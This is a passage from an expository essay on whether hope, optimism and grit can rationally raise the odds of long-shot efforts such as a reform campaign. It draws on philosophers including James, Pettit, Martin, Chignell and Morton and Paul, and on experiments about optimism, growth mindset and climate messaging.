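In further studies, six geometric shapes beside the child made no clear difference, but six unpleasant pictures unconnected with poverty lowered warm glow about as much as six children did. This suggests that bad feelings from any source make helping less appealing. The drop in warm glow was small compared with the differences between individuals, and only the Swedish study of 94 students asked about donations. Some of that study's effect may have come from not knowing which child would get the money.

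The reform could easily prompt the same reaction, though none of these experiments concerned the chance of passing a law. The campaign cuts the chance of failure from 98% to 97%, a reduction of about a hundredth. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% would cut the chance of failure in half. Someone who judges a gain by the share of the chance of failure it removes will find the campaign hardly worth running, although the expected gain is 50 units in both cases.

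### Reasons and explanations

The share of a need that help meets can sometimes matter. If survivors in a half-supplied camp would catch the disease again, supplying the whole camp would save more lives than the plane's figures suggest. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered this, but only seven of the 54 students in their first experiment mentioned reinfection, and several of those used it to argue for helping the larger camp. In such cases, meeting the whole need has a larger *V*, which the expected-value rule already counts. Otherwise, the share explains why people get discouraged but doesn't give them a reason to stop, as most people in *Proportion dominance* concluded about their own choices.

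The certainty effect is harder to classify. Buchak would allow a person to value guarantees as the money managers did, if they still endorsed doing so on reflection. But her theory doesn't recommend any particular attitude to risk. Tversky and Kahneman's formula also rises from 0 to 1, so it meets her conditions for *r*, and a person who adopted it would be more willing to run the campaign than an expected-value maximiser. To quit for Buchak's reason, the campaigners would need to be consistently averse to risk, for small chances of good results as well as large ones, and they would also have to stop buying lottery tickets.

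They can test whether they have such an aversion by describing the campaign's effect in three equivalent ways. It raises the reform's chance of success from 2% to 3%, makes success 50% more likely, and cuts the chance of failure by about a hundredth. If a supporter would work for the reform under one description but not another, the wording is affecting the decision, and they have not yet found out how much risk they are willing to take.

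## Can attitudes raise the odds, and is it rational to adopt them for that?

The fatalistic inference applies to attitudes as well as actions. Someone who sees no point in campaigning for a reform with a 2% chance will usually see no point in hoping for it either, or in resolving to continue when the campaign goes badly. But people who hope may work longer and better than people who have lost heart. If so, an attitude can change the odds, and any calculation of whether to give up should take that into account.

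### When believing helps

In his 1895 essay *Is Life Worth Living?*, the American philosopher and psychologist William James imagines a climber who can escape from a bad position only by a terrible leap. James argues that a climber who expects to make the leap will be steadier, while one who doubts will hesitate, tremble and fall. He concludes that whichever belief the climber holds will turn out to be true, so the climber should choose the one that saves them.

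Believing "I will make it" can raise the odds of success without guaranteeing it. Suppose a confident jump succeeds 80% of the time and a nervous one 40%. Confidence doubles the climber's chance, but a climber who feels certain of success still falls one time in five. The belief "I have an 80% chance" is accurate, as long as holding it is enough to make the climber jump confidently.

A belief raises the odds of an outcome only if the outcome depends partly on what the believer does and the belief makes them do it better. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, contrasts jumping a creek, where hoping to succeed helps, with Sunday's weather, which hoping cannot improve. Confidence can also do harm, for instance by leading someone to jump without looking at the landing.

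Low expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Suppose a team tries hard only if it expects at least a 30% chance of success, and trying hard raises the chance from 5% to 35%.

| Chance the team expects | What it does | Its actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Makes little effort | 5% |
| 20% | Makes little effort | 5% |
| 35% | Tries hard | 35% |
| 90% | Tries hard | 35% |

Only two of these expectations are accurate, 5% and 35%, and each is accurate because the team holds it. If 100 such teams all expect a 5% chance, about five will succeed. Their forecast will be right, and nobody will discover that about 30 more could have succeeded. So accurate pessimistic forecasts are weak evidence that trying hard would have failed, unless some of the teams did try hard.

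The team's mistake is to insist on a 30% chance before trying. If success is worth 100 units and trying hard uses 10, the extra effort gains 30 units on average, which is more than it uses, whatever the team expected beforehand. If the team insisted on 50%, no accurate expectation could get it to work, because even its best effort gives it only a 35% chance. Its leaders would then do better to persuade the team that a 35% chance is worth working for than to exaggerate the odds.

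The reform leaves much less room for beliefs of this kind. If the volunteers' confidence determines whether the campaign happens, it raises the reform's chance of passing from 2% to 3%, so an accurate optimist would put the chance at 3%. Expecting the reform to pass would still be unjustified, even though the expectation would help.

Philosophers disagree about whether the benefits of a belief can ever be a reason to hold it. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, assume that they can't. They say that a self-fulfilling belief, if justified, is justified because it will be true once someone holds it, not because holding it would be good. This view allows the team to expect 35%, since its evidence fits both accurate expectations equally well, but not 90%.

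James was more permissive. As a young man he recovered from a breakdown after deciding that "my first act of free will shall be to believe in free will". His later essay *The Will to Believe* defends faith when science can't decide the question, the belief may be true, and people are better off, even now, for holding it. He saw no proof that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear. The team's case is easier to defend than those James had in mind, because a team that expects 35% isn't being fooled.

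### Hope without a better estimate

People can also hope for something they don't expect. On the standard account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), hoping for an outcome means desiring it and believing it is possible. Most versions add that the hoper isn't certain the outcome will happen. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the outcome is more likely than not, or more likely than other people think it is given the evidence. A patient can therefore hope for a miraculous cure while expecting to die, and supporters can hope for the reform while giving it a 2% chance. Some philosophers think hope is rational only above some minimum probability, but the standard account sets no minimum.

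Critics of the standard account of hope say that it can't distinguish hope from despair. *Hope and Agency* retells the philosopher Ariel Meirav's example from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Two prisoners, Andy and Red, both want to be free and both put the chance of escape at one in a thousand. Red stresses how small that chance is, while Andy stresses that escape is possible. Andy hopes and Red does not, although both have the desire and the belief that the standard account requires.

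Meirav's own view is that people hope when they see whatever the outcome depends on, such as fate, nature or God, as good. But people hope to win lotteries, which depend on luck, and they hope for justice under governments they think wicked. Chignell's simpler explanation, in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, is that the prisoners direct their attention differently. Andy dwells on the possibility of the outcome and Red dwells on the odds against it, though neither has to misjudge those odds.

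In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Philip Pettit (2004) says that hope, in its most important form, is a way of acting, and he compares it with precaution. Someone who has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder is often told to plan as if the work will cost $110,000, even if they don't believe it will. They put their own estimate aside because an unexpected bill would be so bad, and they keep to the higher figure even when the news is good.

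Hope guards against a different danger, losing heart. Someone who thinks success is unlikely may stop trying and so make failure certain. Pettit's hopeful person acts as if success had a good chance, and keeps doing so as the evidence for it strengthens or weakens. This also helps when people can't control an outcome, since a person who despairs of surviving an illness may neglect other things they could still achieve.

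Acting as if the odds were better can waste effort, though. Suppose the volunteers act as if the reform had a 50% chance. On the logistic model, in which the campaign multiplies the odds by 1.5, they would value its effect at about 510 units, when it is really worth 50. They might then put ten times too much effort into it. Pettit's advice is safer for keeping up morale in a campaign that people have already found worth running than for deciding how much effort to put into it.

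Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually pretend their chances are better than they are. They accept the odds and think them good enough to try. In her example, two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, join a trial of a drug that typically has less than a 1% chance of working. Both say they hope for a cure. Alan stresses how unlikely a cure is and puts more energy into preparing for his death, while Bess keeps herself going with the thought that she could be the one in a hundred.

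On Martin's account, Bess wants a cure and thinks it possible. She also treats the 1% chance as good enough to permit hopeful activities, such as making plans and imagining her recovery, and treats her desire for a cure as a reason to engage in them. This kind of hope is rational as long as it serves her aims. She can hope this way and still make a will, because a 1% chance can be good enough for daydreaming without being good enough to justify neglecting her family's finances.

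Some critics think Martin describes hope as too reflective, since people can find themselves hoping against their own judgement, as lovers do. *Hope and Agency* similarly objects that both Martin and Pettit treat hope as something a person can decide to have. Listing good reasons to hope seldom makes a despondent friend hopeful, even if the friend agrees they are good. But people may have more control over what they pay attention to and who they spend time with, which would give them some indirect influence over their hopes.

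Volunteers can then be very hopeful and still estimate their odds honestly, because the estimate is about what their campaign can achieve, while hope affects whether they finish it. In the earlier example, a finished campaign gained 30 units and an abandoned one lost 35. If volunteers who lose heart have a 40% chance of finishing, their campaign is worth −9 units on average. If hopeful volunteers have a 70% chance, theirs is worth 10.5. Hope would make the campaign worth starting, even though everybody still thought the reform had at most a 3% chance.

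Bovens adds that hope can correct a bias against good risks. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a coin bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused a single bet but said he would take a hundred of them, which together have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money. Bovens thinks that hope helps people accept good bets one at a time by drawing attention to the possible gain. Fear similarly helps people refuse bad bets by drawing attention to the losses.

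### Grit and the evidence against you

Hope is harder to defend when setbacks accumulate. Psychologists call the capacity to persevere with difficult, long-term goals "grit." Morton and Paul argue that people who lack grit do not always lack willpower. A graduate student whose articles journals keep rejecting may give up because she has concluded that she won't succeed, not because she gave in to a temptation to rest. The setbacks are real evidence, and a gritty person responds to it differently.

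Morton and Paul think this response can be rational. Evidence seldom settles how much of it a person needs before changing their mind. People reasonably ask for more when a mistake would be serious, such as when a lot depends on whether the bank is open. Two people with the same evidence can therefore rationally reach different conclusions, although some philosophers deny this. Morton and Paul say a person may use whichever standard best serves their other aims, as long as it is compatible with the aim of believing truly. Someone committed to a difficult goal may therefore require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before concluding that they will fail.

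The example of the project that might be impossible, used in the case for dropping long shots, leaves no such freedom, because its probabilities were given and only one estimate is correct after each failure. A novelist has to estimate the probabilities. Suppose a writer thinks a new book is as likely as not to be publishable, and six publishers turn it down. If a publisher accepts a publishable book 20% of the time, the chance that this one is publishable has fallen to about 21%. If publishers accept even publishable books only 5% of the time, it is still about 42%. Both views of publishers might be reasonable, and a committed writer could start from the second, which makes rejections weaker evidence against the book.

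Even then, the writer can't choose the more encouraging number. On the forgiving view, the chance that the next publisher will accept the book is only about 2%, compared with 4% on the other view. A writer who holds the forgiving view has more reason to believe in the book but must also expect many more rejections.

Morton and Paul defend this resistance to evidence because a person who quits whenever another option looks better will rarely finish anything difficult. Their argument is most convincing when early setbacks are poor predictors of the final result, since someone who reacts to every bad week will often switch by mistake. When the evidence is good, a calculation that includes the progress lost by switching already gives persistence the right weight.

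They also grant that some people persist out of delusion and ought to quit. Popular books on grit leave this out when they treat optimism as justified because it is useful. A person in poverty, or one who faces severe discrimination, may do better by responding quickly to bad news, because a long mistake would hurt them more. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that the account makes it hard to reconcile how a person reasons before and after committing to a goal. For example, the same evidence might be enough to stop a student from starting a doctorate but not enough to make her leave.

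Others have proposed that committed people should refuse to reconsider, at least until a serious problem arises. Morton and Paul reply that the setbacks that call for grit are often serious problems. Also, an aspiring writer who never looks at feedback can't improve.

Berislav Marušić defends the bolder view that if you sincerely resolve to run a marathon, you ought to believe that you will, although many people who make the same resolution never reach the start. As long as running it is up to you, he thinks, the failure rate may affect how you train, but you shouldn't use it to predict whether you will run, because you settle that by deciding. He counts something as up to you if you won't fail as long as you try and keep trying.

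Morton and Paul point out that people who need grit seldom know that continued effort will be enough. A new doctoral student, for example, can't yet tell whether she has the ability. Passing the reform isn't up to the volunteers, who will probably lose even if they do everything right. But whether they finish their own campaign is largely up to them, so Marušić's view would let them resolve to finish it and believe that they will. Despite their resolution, an organiser deciding whether to rely on them should still consider how often such volunteers drop out, especially if an abandoned campaign would damage the reform.

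### The same odds, a different appetite for risk

In *Hope as a Source of Grit*, Rioux (2022) thinks that some people persevere even though they judge their chances no differently from people who give up. She describes Gabriel and Jules, who have each spent two years writing a first novel and been rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel revises his book and sends it out again.

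Martin would say that Gabriel's daydreams have shown him new reasons to want success. She describes a writer trying to get pregnant who imagines working on a novel while her baby naps and realises that motherhood might enrich her writing. Rioux replies that daydreams can also put people off, and that some desires are already as strong as they can be. Her example is a couple whose son disappeared eight years ago. Both parents long to find him, but only the father is still searching.

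Her explanation is that hopeful people focus on how good success would be, and so give more weight to an action that might turn out very well than to one that will probably turn out fairly well. She models this in Buchak's risk-weighted theory by giving hopeful people a function that makes small chances count for more instead of less.

Suppose a supporter weights each outcome by the square root of its probability. The reform's 2% chance then counts as 14.1% and its 3% chance as 17.3%, so the campaign is worth about 159 units to them, over three times its expected value. They would also value a one in 10 million chance of winning 5 million units at about 1,581 units, although its expected value is half a unit. And they would undervalue safety, since raising a chance from 98% to 99% would be worth only about 25 units to them instead of 50. Rioux accepts that such hope becomes unreasonable when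 it damages a person's other projects, and by that standard this supporter should at least avoid lotteries.

Rioux's account shows how hope could make persistence rational without changing any belief. But a cautious person can also persevere, as Morton and Paul note, so an appetite for risk is probably only one source of grit. Gabriel may also have a simpler reason to continue. If he loves writing, two more years of it may be a smaller sacrifice for him than for Jules, and then persisting would have a higher ordinary expected value than quitting for him but not for Jules.

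### Arguments against despair

Someone who despairs about climate change may think that the world will miss its targets, or that their own emission cuts achieve nothing. These two kinds of despair need different answers. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argued in *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014) that the judgements behind despair over personal emission cuts are unsound. Missing a target does not make further cuts useless either, because each additional amount of warming increases the damage.

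Chignell considers a woman named Hope who accepts that her own efforts will almost certainly make no difference. She believes that buying certain products, such as factory-farmed chicken, is wrong, for reasons that don't depend on making a difference. But the industry kills about 2,000 birds a second, and thinking about this discourages her so much that she starts to give in. Chignell calls this state despair, a combination of dejection at the long odds and a loss of resolve to do what she still thinks is right.

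Kant saw the same danger. He thought that even a righteous atheist would lose heart without faith in a God who will see justice done, since he would be surrounded by deceit and violence and would expect everyone to end in the same grave. Chignell's argument relies on other people instead of God. A somewhat shortened version follows.

1. Hope ought not to buy the product.
2. Unless she can seriously hope that her boycott will eventually make a significant difference, she will become dejected.
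3. If she becomes dejected, she will almost certainly give up the boycott.
4. So she has a strong moral reason to keep up that hope.
5. A serious hope requires her to accept that the outcome is a real possibility, with some idea of how it could come about.
6. So she has a strong moral reason to accept that there is such a way.

Her purchase might be the one that triggers an order for thousands more chickens, but this is so unlikely that few people could keep their minds on it. She might also cause many others to join the boycott, but she isn't famous and has good evidence that she won't. Chignell prefers the possibility that her choice is a sign of other people's choices. If her reasons persuade her, and especially if she is rather weak-willed, they will probably persuade many others somewhere, at some time. Since the evidence doesn't settle this, he thinks she may accept it on moral grounds,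 as an article of faith in other people.

He adds safeguards, most of them from Kant, to separate this from wishful thinking. Hope must abstain because it is right, not because she expects results. She can't accept anything she has strong reason to think false, and she must give up her faith if it has bad moral effects.

The argument depends on steps 2 and 3, which are claims about psychology. Chignell admits that some people have enough willpower to do without such support. His preferred possibility also has a weakness. If Hope abstains only because she has worked through an argument that few other people know, her choice is weaker evidence of what they will do. Causal decision theorists would also insist that evidence of others abstaining doesn't mean she has caused more people to abstain. The thought that others are abstaining may comfort her, but it gives her no further reason to boycott.

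Kant may also have valued hope as a protection against misanthropy. Yuen (2024), in *Kant on Hope's Value and Misanthropy*, reads him as saying that people who recognise a duty to future generations and keep seeing others violate it will probably come to hate humanity unless they hope that it is improving. A volunteer who despises the legislators and the public is unlikely to persuade them, so this hope could be useful even to someone who cares only about results.

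### Where hope does harm

Bovens thinks hope is usually good for people, but one danger he lists is wishful thinking. He compares hoping without exaggerating the odds to showing self-control with peanuts within reach. Vividly imagining success can make it harder to tell fantasy from fact. People also know that hope sometimes helps, as in the creek example, and wrongly assume it will help in cases where it can't.

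Another danger is that hope makes a bad situation bearable. Peasants who expect a better harvest next year may not revolt, and someone who hopes a partner will stop drinking may stay too long. Hoping a mark on the skin is harmless can delay a visit to a doctor. In these cases, hope for one outcome lowers the chance of a better one. The reform's supporters could make the same mistake if their hope that the next committee chair will be friendlier keeps them from campaigning now.

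Hope can also grow into an obsession that takes effort from everything else. The square-root supporter is an extreme case. One safeguard is to decide early, while one can still judge the odds calmly, what evidence would be enough to end the attempt, as in the stopping example.

Finally, if attitudes improve the odds, people may blame those who fail for having the wrong attitude, which can be unfair. In the team example, suppose 100 teams believe in themselves and try hard, and 100 don't. About 65 of the first group will fail, and 95 of the second. Anyone who assumes that a failed team lacked confidence will be wrong about 41% of the failures. The mistake is worse in illnesses where the patient's attitude has little or no effect on the disease.

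Morton and Paul raise a similar worry about schools. Programmes that teach children to persist, without considering whether they live in poverty or face discrimination, could do more harm than good and could lead adults to treat a lack of money or opportunity as a lack of character.

### Does raising expectations work?

People who score high on tests of grit tend to persist more, but this is weak evidence that raising somebody's grit would help. They may be confident because they have done well before. The Jubilee Centre's *Is Grit the Magic Elixir of Good Character* (2016) argues that the best-known findings, such as those on which cadets drop out of the US military academy at West Point, show mainly that persevering people persevere. It cites a study of 4,642 British 16-year-olds in which grit added nothing substantial to conscientiousness, which psychologists were already measuring.

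Experiments give better evidence about causes. Morton and Paul describe one by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker (2012) on tests of spatial reasoning, in which men usually do better than women. When the researchers required everyone to answer every question, the gap all but disappeared. This suggests that low confidence had lowered some women's scores by leading them to skip questions they could have answered. It also suggests that making it harder to stop can improve results without changing anyone's beliefs.

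*(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), by Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore, tested whether optimism improves performance. Optimism made people persist longer, but it improved their performance less than other participants had predicted. Extra effort helps only where success depends on it, and the experiments suggest that people overestimate how often that is the case.

Teaching children to persist has had larger effects in at least one setting. *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better* (Sule Alan, Teodora Boneva and Seda Ertac, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Turkish elementary schools. Pupils who had lessons in persistence put more effort into building their ability at a task, and so were more likely to succeed at it. Two and a half years later, they scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on a mathematics test, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the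 class to about the 58th percentile. But the lessons were part of ordinary schooling over a long period, and they may have taught study habits as well as attitudes.

Shorter programmes usually achieve much less. Many of them teach a "growth mindset", the belief that people can develop their intelligence. The largest well-known trial, by David Yeager and colleagues (2019), gave about 12,000 American students an online lesson lasting less than an hour. It raised the grades of lower-achieving students by 0.10 grade points. The gain is small, but it is in results as well as effort, and the lesson was very cheap.

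Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne (2023) are more sceptical. They combined 63 studies of such programmes, with 97,672 students, and found an average improvement in achievement of 0.05 standard deviations, but this was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished. In the six highest-quality studies, the average was 0.02. Researchers with a financial interest in good results reported larger effects. Struggling students could still benefit despite the low average, as they did in Yeager's trial, but a typical school shouldn't expect much improvement.

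Some older findings about self-doubt have become less certain too. In a 1995 experiment, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson found that Black students did worse on a verbal test when they were told it measured their ability. One explanation is that reminders of a stereotype make people doubt themselves. Morton and Paul, who use this idea, note that other researchers doubt whether such results can be replicated, especially those about women and mathematics.

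For long shots like the reform, the most relevant experiments concern messages about a problem that one person can't solve. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One gave examples of successful collective action, and another used frightening facts to provoke negative emotions. The frightening facts increased willingness to share information about climate change the most, by 12.1%. Other interventions produced the largest gains in belief in climate change (2.3%) and support for climate policies (2.6%).

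The researchers also measured effort, by letting participants do a tedious task that paid for planting real trees. None of the 11 interventions, not even an encouraging message, made people do more of it. Several made them do less, perhaps because participants had already spent time on the intervention. A gloomy message didn't stop people from spreading the word. But the experiment lasted only minutes, and a volunteer has to stay hopeful for a whole campaign.
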